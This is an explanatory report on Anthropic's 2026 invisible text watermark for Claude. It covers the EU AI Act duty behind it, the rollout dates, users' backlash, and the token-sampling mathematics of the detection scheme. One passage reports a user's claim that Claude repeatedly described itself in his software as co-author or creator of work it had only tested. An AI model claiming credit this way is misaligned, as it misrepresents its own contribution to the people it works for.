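# The August 2026 backlash against watermarks in Claude's text

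## What Anthropic announced and what EU law required

Claude is a family of large language models from the American company Anthropic. People use it in a chat app, in tools for programming and office work, and in other companies' software, which connects to the models through a developer interface (the API). In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude's text would carry an invisible watermark, worldwide and with no opt-out, citing a new duty under the European Union's AI Act. Some users protested and some cancelled. Many of them feared that a client, an employer or a university could learn they had used AI.

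A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often more than one token would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which the model could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Normally a random number determines the choice. A text watermark ties that randomness to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the word choices that readers cannot see. A detector with the key can test for the pattern and estimate how likely it is that Claude processed the text.

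When Claude produces an image or another file of a supported type (Anthropic's examples are .png, .jpg and .svg), it attaches Content Credentials, a small signed note in the file's metadata that records that Claude made or processed the file. The format is an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers also use, and any software that supports the standard can read the note. A screenshot or a change of format can remove it. The note is close to useless for prose because, as Edwards (2026) points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, all such metadata disappears once somebody copies the text into an email or a plain text editor. Text therefore gets a watermark in the words themselves, which is copied along with them.

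### The announcement

In July 2026 Anthropic signed the EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act's marking rules. Anthropic says there are around 190 signatories, and *Claude AI Watermark* (Lawson, 2026) lists Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI among them. The legal duty to mark AI-generated content began to apply on 2 August.

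Most users seem to have heard of the plan from Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Lawson dates the page to 11 August, but it may well have gone up on the 10th, because Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) was online at 5:10 a.m. US Eastern time on the 11th. The page was a dry compliance document, and Anthropic left the technical guidance on detection and the means of checking a text for the mark until later. On 14 August Anthropic published the longer post with the weather example to answer questions it had received in the meantime.

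The watermark would apply to text from every supported model in the Claude app, the API, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Claude Tag, and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It would apply in every country where Anthropic offers Claude. DesignRush, a site for marketing and design agencies, reported that there was no opt-out. *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a later email in which Anthropic confirmed this to its API customers. Customers cannot switch the watermark off, even through a cloud partner, because Anthropic applies it in the model itself, not in individual products.

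### Which models carried the mark, and from when

In August, much of the press wrote as if the watermark were already live. Tom's Guide ran the headline *Claude is watermarking every response*. Lawson wrote that Claude "now watermarks all AI-generated text", and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote that Anthropic "is now putting an invisible watermark" on text from its models.

They were almost certainly wrong about the timing. Anthropic had promised to mark models that it launched on or after 2 August, and by the middle of August it had launched none. The models people were using, such as Opus 5 (the subject of *Claude Debuts Another Opus*), came out before the duty began. The post of 14 August begins "Future Claude models". The law applied from 2 August and the policy covered models "launched on or after" that date, so a hurried reader could mistakenly combine these into "since 2 August".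 Barnes & Thornburg gave the launch-date condition correctly in the very next sentence.

Anthropic released the first models with the watermark, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. They are the same model, but Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026) listed the watermark among the new features, and TechSpot described the pair as the first new Claude models to have it. Digital Citizen's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 Add Invisible Watermarks* adds that they were the first Claude models released after 2 August.

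Claude's text could therefore have carried the mark during the protests only if Anthropic had added it to an older model in the second half of August without announcing it. There is no sign that it did. On 14 August Anthropic said that older models would follow "over the coming months", and Digital Citizen still described that step as pending in September. On the available evidence, Claude's text was unmarked during the protests. People who cancelled in August did so in anticipation of the watermark. None of them had yet had writing flagged by it, and Anthropic had not yet released a detector that could do so.

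The older models got the watermark in stages over the autumn. The table below combines launch dates from Anthropic's *Release notes* and MacRumors, the email that Cornelißen describes, and two dated versions of the help page.

| Claude models | When their text began to carry the watermark |
| --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | At launch, 1 September 2026 |
| Opus 5.5 | At launch |
| Sonnet 5.5 | At launch, 28 September |
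| Haiku 5.5 | At launch, 7 October |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | At launch, 9 November |
| Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | By 10 November |
| Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | From 3 November, a few days later on Amazon's cloud |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Between 10 November and 3 December, going by the help page |

In the email, Anthropic gave 3 November as the date it would start watermarking text from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But the 10 November version of its page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists no text watermark for Opus 4.6. Either the change was delayed by at least a week, or the page had not been updated.

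By 3 December the help page listed nineteen models, all with the text watermark on Anthropic's own products. This timing fits EU law, which gave providers until 2 December to make their older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable on the six oldest models in the list (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6) when a developer changes the settings "temperature", "top_p" or "top_k". These settings control how the model draws at random from its candidate tokens, and the watermark depends on controlling that draw. Cornelißen notes that this gap does not exist from Opus 4.7 onward, because the API returns an error for any request that sets its own values. In principle, a developer could still get unmarked text from an older Claude model at the end of 2026, but someone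 using a current model in the chat app could not.

### What Article 50(2) demands

The requirement behind the watermarks is Article 50(2) of the AI Act. Providers of AI systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" must make sure that the output is marked in a machine-readable format and can be detected as artificially generated or manipulated. The words "or manipulated" extend the provision beyond text that a machine wrote from scratch.

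The law requires technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but doesn't prescribe a technique. Providers may take account of cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* cites a legal commentary that interprets this clause as a principle of proportionality, under which a provider must adopt the best solution reasonably available but need not guarantee the result. A text watermark that a determined person can remove may therefore satisfy the law.

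The Code of Practice adds detail to the Act. It is advisory, although regulators would take it very much into account in any enforcement, according to Edwards, an honorary professor at the University of Glasgow's CREATe centre. In its section on what "robust" means, signatories undertake to identify plausible real-world attacks on their marks and are encouraged to keep that assessment up to date. According to United Nations University, the Code also exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, which is too short for a detector to work with. Anthropic wrote in its explanatory post that the Code "requires" providers to mark text, but the binding duty is in the Act. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it has met that duty.

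None of this requires people who use Claude to tell anyone. The Act has a separate disclosure duty for AI-generated text, but Barnes & Thornburg describe it as narrow. It generally applies only to text published to inform the public on a defined list of public-interest topics, and it does not apply if a person with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the content and documented the review. A cover letter or a consultant's report to a client would normally fall outside it, though a contract or a university's rules may still require disclosure. The law therefore left most users free not to mention AI, while requiring their supplier to make its involvement detectable. Most of the people who objected in August had been relying on that freedom or thought they might want to.

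In its post, Anthropic names only the EU Act. Edwards suggests that it may also have had in mind a "very similar" Californian statute, the AI Transparency Act, which came into force on the same day.

### Text that Claude only edited

Article 50(2) has a disputed exception: the duty to mark does not apply where an AI system performs an "assistive function for standard editing". Many people use Claude this way, asking it to correct the grammar in drafts they wrote themselves. Anthropic marks the words the model produces whether the user asked for an essay or a proofread, and it acknowledges on the help page that a person's own writing can come back with a Claude mark. Critics, notably small-business users and people on Reddit, argued that this went further than the Act requires.

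Edwards answers that the exception removes a duty but does not create a ban. Saying that a provider need not add a mark to edited text is, in her words, "not the same as saying it cannot be added". Anthropic's method works on individual tokens, and at Claude's scale it seems reasonable to her not to separate text that Claude wrote from text to which it contributed. She also argues that the provision is meant to alert people that a text *may* be artificially generated or manipulated, not to settle who wrote it. If the law allowed a watermark only on text that came entirely from a machine, she thinks, the provision would be reduced to almost nothing.

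This reading of the words is hard to fault, but it also means the critics are right that when Claude does only standard editing, Anthropic is marking text that the Act would have let it leave alone. It does so because of how it built the system. How much this matters in practice depends on how many words Claude changes. A few corrected commas leave almost no room for a watermark, whereas a translation is entirely Claude's wording.

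### Why the mark applies worldwide

In its August post, Anthropic said it was marking text outside Europe because it did not yet have "a durable way" to limit the watermark to particular regions. It added that it would keep evaluating other approaches. In December, the help page still described the marking as worldwide.

United Nations University calls this a choice, not a legal obligation, because Article 50(2) binds only AI systems used within the EU. It guesses that the motive was operational, since one version of Claude is simpler and cheaper to build and test than two. That is plausible and compatible with what Anthropic said. Sorting users by country would also miss some text that ends up in the EU. An agency in Chicago may draft a press release with Claude for a client in Munich, and Anthropic cannot know, when the model writes the text, that people in the EU will read it.

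This makes the phrase about a "durable way" easier to understand, though Anthropic did not explain it. It does not make worldwide marking a legal requirement. EU law does not, on any reading, cover a Brazilian student's essay for a Brazilian university, but Claude marks it anyway. To that extent, the complaint from users outside Europe that they were living under somebody else's rule was accurate.

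### Other companies that signed the Code

Anthropic told users that watermarks would not be unique to Claude, because other major developers had signed the same Code and would be "implementing their own". By August 2026 Google had done so, and the others were still expected to.

Google already watermarked text from its Gemini models, as AInauten's *AI Models Are Watermarking Text* notes, and Anthropic's system is a version of SynthID-Text, the method Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Edwards writes that Google started nearly three years before the Claude announcement, and finds it strange that there was no similar outcry. Gemini's users had much the same grounds for complaint, so their silence makes it harder to read the August protests as opposition to watermarks in general. But it may only mean that few of them knew about the watermark.

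OpenAI had also signed the Code, but Axios found on 12 August that OpenAI was mainly marking images and audio. AInauten reported that OpenAI had no text watermark yet but planned to introduce one. Meta and Microsoft had signed the same commitments, but these accounts don't describe either company as already marking text. A Claude subscriber who switched in August to avoid watermarks would have found one at Google but not yet at OpenAI.

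## What Claude users said in August 2026

Users began complaining almost as soon as Anthropic published its help page. The News International's *Claude’s invisible watermarks on AI-generated text spark users backlash* (2026) was online by 4:29 a.m. New York time on Tuesday 11 August. By Friday, dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark. Business Insider interviewed four people who said they had cancelled, some of whom shared confirmations, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). Anthropic said it had seen no overall rise in cancellations.

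People were angry for several different reasons. Some feared that a client, employer or university would learn they used AI. Others worried that watermarks would affect their own writing when Claude had only proofread or translated it. Some resented that a European rule applied to them outside Europe, or that a paid product had changed in a way that didn't benefit customers. Many distrusted Anthropic. Most of the people reporters named had more than one of these complaints, so any grouping is somewhat arbitrary.

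### Clients, employers and universities

Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, used Claude for code reviews and translations. On 11 August he cancelled Claude Max, which starts at 100 dollars a month, and gave the watermark as his main reason. He worried that an AI label on code he shipped to clients could raise questions about authorship or "trigger contract penalties", according to Business Insider's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates*. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the interviews, adds that he took the watermark as a signal to look at Chinese AI providers and learn to use other models.

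The contract penalties are the most concrete harm anybody named that week, but it isn't clear whether the contracts Rajtmajer had in mind forbid any use of AI or forbid AI-written code but allow AI review. If they forbid any use, he was already breaking them, and the watermark would only have let the client find out. If they allow AI review, a client could misread the mark and penalise him for something he hadn't done.

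Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, told Business Insider that the watermarking plan made him uneasy, and he cancelled his Claude Max subscription on 12 August. He had used Claude mainly to build apps and tools, but also for research and revision at work. He feared that original writing would carry the watermark even if Claude had only translated it, checked the spelling, fixed the citations or lightly summarised a paragraph, and that this would cause trouble in academic and professional settings with strict rules on AI. He was moving his programming to Cursor, an AI coding tool, and to Grok 4.6, a model from Elon Musk's AI company.

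Stevan Bogosavljević, a senior software engineer from Montenegro, cancelled his Claude subscription in July, although he is sometimes counted among the people who left over the watermark. He cancelled because of declining quality, restricted access to Anthropic's best models and stronger alternatives. The watermark confirmed his decision. He didn't want an invisible mark in code he delivered to clients, because it could raise questions about authorship, compliance or the client's own policies.

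Marketers also worried about platforms. One X user feared the mark would make it easier for platforms to spot AI-generated material and ignore it, according to AskFuzz's *Anthropic's Claude watermark sparks AI content debate*.

Students are almost absent from these accounts, although they are the first people one would expect to worry about detection. Villarroya mentioned academic rules and several articles mentioned universities, but none of the people named in these reports was a student worried about coursework. A student who hands in essays written by Claude has good reason not to give a reporter their name, as does a consultant whose clients think they are paying for human work. Press interviews therefore probably understate the fear of exposure, though it is impossible to say by how much.

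### Writers who wanted a proofreader

Richard Echols, an AI consultant in the US state of Georgia, used Claude to produce documentation for businesses. He cancelled Claude Max on 12 August and called the watermark a major factor. He worried about documents where he had written the underlying material himself and used Claude only for edits. He told Business Insider that "they add the watermark anyway". Greater Belize Media's *Claude’s New Watermark Has Users Seeing Red* reported that the radio host Erick Erickson, who used Claude to proofread, called the change ridiculous for much the same reason.

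The blogger Rands, author of the management book *Managing Humans*, made this complaint most fully. In *RIP Claude*, posted on his blog Rands in Repose on 13 August 2026, he said he had written all of his upcoming book himself but had for years used AI tools for editing, research and "data wrangling". He took the announcement to mean that proofreading, translation and summarising would all mark his text, and that a critique could too if he pasted part of Claude's reply into the draft. He objected that there was no opt-out, that Anthropic had not promised to tell users when it switched the watermark on for older models, and that the whole burden of the change fell on him.

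Rands had happily paid for Claude Max since it first appeared, and despite his essay's title he had not cancelled. He was setting up checks to keep Claude's words out of his projects, researching other tools for his writing work, and "getting in the mindset to cancel". On 15 August, after Anthropic had explained the system, he added that the promised detector would not be able to tell Claude's writing from heavy editing by Claude, and would not work well on small samples or light edits. Its weakness on light edits should reassure someone who mostly wants typos fixed, but he did not withdraw the complaint.

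He didn't mind a mark on his software, since he made no claim to have written the code. "Watermark away", he wrote of Claude Code. Rajtmajer and Bogosavljević did mind a mark on code, because they delivered it to clients as their professional work. People seem to have minded the mark much more where they expected to be judged as the author.

The replies under the essay show why an honest writer might worry. One reader wrote that any use of a language model in creative work killed all interest in it, and compared it to a pub watering down its beer. Another advised Rands to go back to a human editor, and said that learning AI had "barely grazed" a book was more frustrating than finding a typo. Rands answered that he never used AI for the writing, only for proofing. Anthropic's usual reassurance is that a mark shows only that Claude processed the text, not who wrote it. These readers object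 even to that, so Rands could still lose some of his audience if everybody interpreted the mark correctly.

Many other people had the same fear with less at stake. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI faces wave of cancellations over new invisible watermark feature* (2026) describes professionals who relied on Claude to proofread, summarize, check references and improve code. Axios pointed out that a press release drafted by people could end up with an AI signature if a communications team had Claude clean it up or translate it. In Korean, *클로드 이용자 상대 음모다”…앤트로픽 AI 워터마크 도입에 ‘구독취소’ 반발* (한, 2026) reports that some users feared penalties if a detector classed an entire text as AI-generated when Claude had only polished it. Lilian Edwards, writing for CREATe, found the same fear among fiction writers. She thinks the trouble lies in social norms about using AI and doesn't blame Anthropic.

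One Slashdot reader, kmleon, had a complaint about credit from before the watermark. He had built software with his own AI tool and asked Claude only to do some testing. He then found about a dozen places, spread over a year, where Claude had described itself as co-author of his work or as the creator of all of it. These were visible notes that he could delete, unrelated to the watermark's statistical pattern, but they make it easier to understand why people resented the idea of Claude signing things.

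Slashdot commenters suggested asking Claude for a list of corrections and typing them into the original by hand, and one offered a prompt that returns a table of errors, fixes and reasons. Another commenter found this silly and asked whether people also retype every word that their spellchecker corrects. The workaround largely keeps Claude's wording out of a text, but it is tedious for a book and useless for a translation.

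Some people who made the proofreading complaint probably wanted to pass off Claude's writing as their own, but others were open about using AI. Rands told all his readers what he used it for. Moon, in *A Digital Scarlet Letter*, promises to "openly celebrate the machine in the room" and objects only to publishers and readers treating a mark as a verdict, which he expects to catch honest people more often than dishonest ones.

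### A European rule and a paid product

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* quotes an X user with a paid subscription who asked, "Why should I, being a non EU citizen watermark my work". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, approves of the watermark and considers this particular EU rule harmless, but he counts the EU's role among the legitimate concerns. If the EU can change what a chatbot writes for people in Texas, it might one day try to impose requirements on the content as well. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies would respond by threatening to withdraw from Europe or by applying the restrictions only there.

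Other users objected on principle to changing a product for somebody else's benefit. Eleanor Berger, answering a survey that Mowshowitz cites, said she wasn't worried about the watermark but didn't want to accept changes to the output of a service she paid for when they didn't serve her needs, "even if it's harmless". She compared the watermark to DRM, the copy protection on films and games, and said that more changes like it would push her towards open models, which people can run on their own machines.

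Mowshowitz replies that every model results from thousands or millions of decisions, many not made for the customer, and that people get angry only when they notice one. That is true, but it doesn't really answer Berger. She can accept that Anthropic balances many interests when it trains a model and still object to a signal that it adds to her text for third parties to read. Her objection would apply even if nobody ever built a detector, so fear of being found out cannot explain it.

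John Gruber at first guessed that Anthropic would hide invisible characters in Claude's text. When he learned that the watermark worked through word choice, he wrote *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) on Daring Fireball. He argued that words should serve the writer's purpose and that a company has no business choosing them for any other reason. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* agreed with Gruber and called the anger understandable. Part of the dispute is the factual question of whether the watermark makes the prose worse, but Gruber's principle doesn't depend on the answer.

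Santiago Alessandro Rivera Martínez, a software engineer and founder of the digital agency Directa, cancelled that week because the watermark deepened his worry about relying too heavily on one supplier, which can change a service's rules, features or limits after a customer has built a whole workflow on it. A price rise might have had the same effect. He wanted to be able to move the AI part of his work elsewhere.

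### Older quarrels with Anthropic

Some of the anger was left over from earlier disputes. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a wave of complaints that Claude's performance had declined and that Anthropic had not been candid about its changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the company had lowered the model's default "effort" to medium because users had complained that it used too many tokens per task. According to Fortune, the accusations were especially dangerous for Anthropic because it had tried harder than any other AI company to build a reputation for transparency. A compliance page that announced an invisible mark without explaining how it worked was unlikely to reassure users who already doubted the company's candor.

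Many of the August posts brought up old grievances. One commenter under Rands' essay connected the watermark to Anthropic's crackdown on using Claude subscriptions with other companies' software. On X, some people who said they were cancelling also cited a Wall Street Journal article about the past business practices of the wife of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the Korean report, users called the watermark a plot against innocent Claude users.

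John Ennis, whom Gizmodo describes as a "math and AI influencer", posted a screenshot of his cancellation on Saturday 15 August and gave Anthropic's "ridiculous watermark idea" as one reason. Unlike most of the posters, he offered proof that he had cancelled. In the same post, which Ubergizmo reproduces, he remarked that complaints about Claude do well on X. That is a good reason not to judge the mood of Claude's customers from X, because posts that attract attention encourage more of the same kind. Gizmodo adds that people regularly complain about AI companies there and claim to be cancelling, and thought the backlash might be "a blip" or less.

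### Users who welcomed the mark

Many people supported the watermark. Aadit Sheth, co-founder of the executive communications firm The Narrative Company, wrote on X on 11 August that audiences should be able to tell whether what they read reflects a person's own thinking. Others hoped the watermark would help AI developers keep machine-written text out of their training data, since models can deteriorate when they train on too much of it. Bernoff, who writes about business writing, welcomed the watermark in *Why AI text watermarks like Claude's are a great tool against slop*.

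Some businesses were unconcerned. In *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content*, Seer Interactive told worried marketers that Google had never used Gemini's watermark to rank anything. The agency had never hidden its own use of AI, so it had little to fear from a detector.

Slashdot's readers were divided, and often rude. One replied "Perfect" to the phrase "scarlet letter", and another looked forward to teachers failing generated essays and publishers blacklisting generated books. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that only a product's quality matters, not the tools used to make it. Lawson polled the readers of his AI newsletter and found opinion "genuinely split". People who answer polls in an AI newsletter aren't typical, but the result shows that the loudest posts on X didn't represent the views of all Claude users.

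### Who used the word "cheating"

Much of the press treated the protest as a story about people afraid of getting caught. TechCrunch ran a headline about Claude users who were mad that the watermarks would catch them "cheating". News-One's *Some Claude users are mad that Anthropic’s new watermarks will catch them* (2026) appears to have the same headline, but with "using it at their jobs, classes" instead of "cheating", which is a quite different accusation. Either TechCrunch changed its wording or the site that copied it did. Futurism's headline, repeated by AInauten, was "People Horrified That They'll Be Busted Now That Anthropic Is Watermarking AI Content". Forbes was more sympathetic, at least in the passages Slashdot quotes. It described a "firestorm" on X and users "panicking" that AI-assisted writing would bear a permanent "scarlet letter", and asked whether media companies were normalising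 AI while stigmatising what it produces.

Gizmodo wrote that some users in Business Insider's story "admit" they don't want clients and school faculty to detect AI-generated work when those people expect a human to do it. In Slashdot's and 凤凰网's milder accounts of the interviews, users disliked a lasting mark on their work and worried that traces of AI would turn up in what they delivered to clients. No interviewee in those two accounts said that a client believed a human had done everything, or used the word "cheating" about themselves.

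Most of those who accused objectors of wanting to deceive people were other users. An X poster called Myk is Walking Backwards wrote that users who let Claude generate their final output were "mad that people will be able to know that". Some users in the Korean report said that anyone who objected had been planning to deceive people. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* quotes a Reddit commenter who could think of only one reason not to want watermarks: "to lie to people". It also quotes someone on the other side, who said they had supplied the instructions, the decisions and "countless refinements" and considered Claude just the tool.

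The second Reddit comment is the most interesting because the commenter wasn't just using Claude to proofread, yet doesn't consider themselves a cheat. They seem to accept that Claude wrote the words, and claim the credit for directing it. Whether this is deceptive depends on what the reader expects. The Monash piece, written by a philosopher, supports watermarks but agrees with the complainers that a mark cannot show how somebody used AI or whether they deserve blame for it.

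The interviews show that some paying customers cancelled because they didn't want clients to see a sign of AI. Rajtmajer is the clearest case. We can't tell from the interviews how common this was, because Business Insider found its interviewees among people who had publicly announced a cancellation. That leaves out customers who didn't care and those who cared a great deal but kept quiet.

### Why there was no outcry over Gemini

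Mowshowitz wrote his account of the anger as "a worked example of how people get worked up over approximately nothing". He thinks the main cause was hostility to Anthropic, which he calls "Anthropic Derangement Syndrome", followed by misunderstanding. Many people don't realise that a language model already picks its words partly at random, so they assume that a watermark must replace the "real" answer with a worse one. He also thinks that many people didn't want to get caught, though they would rarely put it that way and might not be fully aware of it. He lists suspicion of the EU as a further cause, along with the word "watermark", which makes people think of defaced stock photos.

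Mowshowitz's best evidence for hostility is that Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 without comparable protest, even though, by his account, the watermark had a public detector. Gemini users with something to hide should have been at least as worried as Claude users, and two years earlier. He concludes that the difference comes mostly from how people feel about Anthropic.

Mowshowitz's own material supports the simpler explanation that few of Gemini's users knew about its watermark. David Manheim, whom he quotes with approval, says of Google's watermark that "no-one noticed". Mowshowitz also writes that customers don't care about invisible changes and get angry when one comes to their attention. That explains the silence over Gemini without any special dislike of Anthropic. His comparison with OpenAI is weaker still, because ChatGPT's users had no text watermark to react to yet.

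A better test is how people reacted once they knew about both watermarks. Anthropic's post of 14 August and reports on the cancellations mentioned Google's watermark, yet Mowshowitz still saw no anger at Google. This supports his view somewhat, but customers usually complain to the company they pay, and Google's watermark was no longer new by August.

Mowshowitz's explanation fits Bogosavljević, who had left before the announcement, and the users who brought up the Wall Street Journal. It fits less well for Rands, who was a contented subscriber until that week, and Berger, whose complaint would apply to any company that did the same. Rajtmajer's interest in Chinese providers makes more sense if he wanted to avoid the mark than if he merely disliked Anthropic. Even the quick survey Mowshowitz cites suggested that most of the concern was about whether the method really had no downside. He replies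 that distrust of Anthropic made people more likely to doubt that claim, which is plausible but hard to check.

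## How the watermark works, as Anthropic explained it

The people who cancelled in the first days knew that Claude's text would carry a watermark, but very little about how it worked. Anthropic's help page hardly described the method. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on Blopig, the blog of an Oxford protein-informatics group, records academics asking whether the mark consisted of invisible characters and whether a search-and-replace would remove it. Gruber had first guessed much the same. Anthropic explained in its 14 August post that the watermark adds no characters, so there are none to remove.

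### Anthropic's own examples

Anthropic explains the watermark using a sentence about the weather, where a reader would hardly care whether Claude wrote "overcast" or "grey". With the watermark on, Claude chooses between them using a number calculated from a secret key and the few words just before. Somebody with the key can repeat the calculation later and check whether the words match it more often than chance would explain. The watermark doesn't make Claude favor "overcast" in general, because other preceding words produce other numbers. It also doesn't make Claude use "nubilous", an obscure synonym that it would almost never have used anyway.

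Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their rolls from the digits of pi. They start at a random place, say the 1,012,845th digit after the decimal point, and take each following digit as the next roll. The game is as unpredictable as one played with dice, but someone with a record of the moves could find the matching digits in pi and conclude that the players had probably used them.

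The comparison shows that numbers can be random enough for a game and still be checkable afterwards, but the game differs from Claude's system in two ways. Anyone can look up pi, while Anthropic keeps its key secret. The players also read pi as one long sequence, so a missing page in the record would make the rest harder to match. Claude's system recalculates its numbers from the last few words at every step, so deleting a paragraph leaves the mark in the others intact.

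Most outlets relayed the explanation fairly closely. Free Press Journal described a key that chooses between "equally natural" ways to complete a sentence, and Android Authority stressed that the system was not a complete solution for detecting generated text. Gizmodo's account was looser. It reported that Anthropic had compared the key to pi for its complexity and randomness, which misses the point of the game. It also said that with a long enough text a detector "will be sure" Claude generated it, but Anthropic claims only that a detector can estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text.

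The published methods that Anthropic cites treat every word the same way, whether or not Claude has alternatives. Where only one word is right, the watermark leaves no trace because there was nothing to choose. Anthropic probably caused a misunderstanding by writing that the watermark "isn't applied" in those places. Raschka likewise said in a video lecture, *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, that Anthropic marks only certain positions. Both descriptions make it sound as if some part of Claude looks for harmless choices and switches the watermark on for them. Anthropic's term for the choices it uses, "low-stakes", is therefore a bit generous. If Claude could plausibly write either of two dates for a battle, the key determines that choice too, with the same odds of an error as without the watermark.

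### Aaronson's scheme, step by step

Anthropic left out the mathematics but named its sources. The older one is a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was then on leave at OpenAI. Aaronson first described it publicly that November, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. By then, Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, had built a working prototype. OpenAI never deployed the scheme, and Aaronson never wrote it up as a paper. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas compactly, with proofs.

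For each new token, the scheme has three steps:

1. The model computes a probability p for every token that could come next, exactly as it would without a watermark.
2. A function combines the secret key with the last few tokens and gives each candidate a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same tokens always produce the same numbers.
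3. The system computes r^(1/p) for each candidate and writes the one with the largest result.

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.8. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.7), about 0.37, and "grey" scores 0.8^(1/0.3), about 0.48, so "grey" wins. If r for "grey" had been 0.6, its score would have been about 0.18 and "overcast" would have won. The exponent 1/p is large for an unlikely token, so the token needs an r very close to 1 to win.

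The handicap preserves the model's probabilities on average. If a token has probability p, its result r^(1/p) falls below a given level x with probability x^p, so its density at x is p·x^(p−1). The other candidates' probabilities add up to 1−p, so all of their results fall below x with probability x^(1−p). The powers of x cancel when the two are multiplied, leaving p at every level. Summing over all levels from 0 to 1 gives p, the token's chance of having the highest result. Averaged over the numbers the key could produce, the model still writes "overcast" 70% of the time and "grey" 30% of the time.

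To check a text, the detector recomputes r for every token and adds up ln(1/(1−r)), which rises steeply as r approaches 1, from 0.7 at r = 0.5 to 2.3 at r = 0.9 and 4.6 at r = 0.99. If the text was written without the key, the r values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1 per token with a variance of 1. The watermarked model tends to choose tokens with a high r, so its text gets a higher total.

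The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. This puzzled a reader of Aaronson's August 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, because if somebody deleted the prompt and the opening lines of a reply, the model would give the remaining words quite different probabilities. Aaronson replied that this was more or less the main technical problem his scheme solved. The number r depends on the key, the token and the few tokens before it, so the detector needs only the key and the text. The probabilities affect which word is chosen, but they aren't used to calculate the score.

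Because the detector doesn't use the model's probabilities, it can't tell which words were free choices, meaning points where the model could plausibly have written more than one next token. It has to count the forced words too, which add noise but no signal. Fernandez and colleagues tried a score that does use the probabilities. It gave far stronger evidence on unaltered text, but the advantage vanished once someone changed the words.

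A simpler method would be to store everything the model writes and check texts against it. One of Aaronson's readers suggested in August that Anthropic could store digests of short chunks instead of the texts themselves. Another replied that Anthropic could then add any text it liked to the database. Aaronson had considered a database in 2022 and worried about privacy, since confirming that the model wrote a given text could reveal how other people had been using the model. A database also can't distinguish text that only the model would have written from text that anybody might produce, such as a list of the first hundred primes. The watermark avoids this problem with the primes because the model has no free choices when listing them, so the list carries no mark.

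### Why long texts carry more evidence

How much evidence a token adds depends on how open the choice was. Fernandez and colleagues show that a token chosen with probability p scores, on average, the harmonic number of 1/p. For two equally likely tokens that is 1 + 1/2, or 1.5, against 1 for unmarked text. The same formula gives these averages for other choices:

| Probabilities of the candidates | Average score in marked text | Excess over unmarked text |
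| --- | --- | --- |
| One certain token | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.26 | 0.26 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Four tokens at 25% each | 2.08 | 1.08 |

The watermark doesn't depend on finding perfect synonyms, because a lopsided choice between words still contributes to it. At 90 to 10, the excess is about half that of an even choice.

The following example uses round numbers and does not describe Anthropic's detector. A text has 400 tokens, roughly 300 English words, of which 100 were even choices between two candidates and 300 were forced. An unmarked text of that length scores 400 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 (the square root of 400). The marked text scores 450 on average, because each of the 100 choices adds half a point. The excess of 50 is 2.5 standard deviations. Under Fernandez and colleagues' exact distribution, about one unmarked text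 in 130 would score at least that high by chance. A university that checked thousands of essays at that threshold would accuse a fair number of innocent people.

In a text four times as long, with 1,600 tokens and 400 such choices, the expected excess also grows fourfold, to 200, but the standard deviation only doubles, to 40. The expected excess is then 5 standard deviations, which fewer than one unmarked text in a million would reach. Doubling the number of standard deviations takes four times as much text. At 200 tokens, the length below which the EU Code exempts a text, the same mixture yields only about 1.8 standard deviations.

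Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* marks eight words in a 55-word paragraph as places where a similar word would have worked. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight match the key, but if each word has an even chance of matching, an unmarked paragraph would get seven or eight matches about once in 28 tries. OpenAI's prototype did reasonably well on real text, and Aaronson reported in 2022 that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

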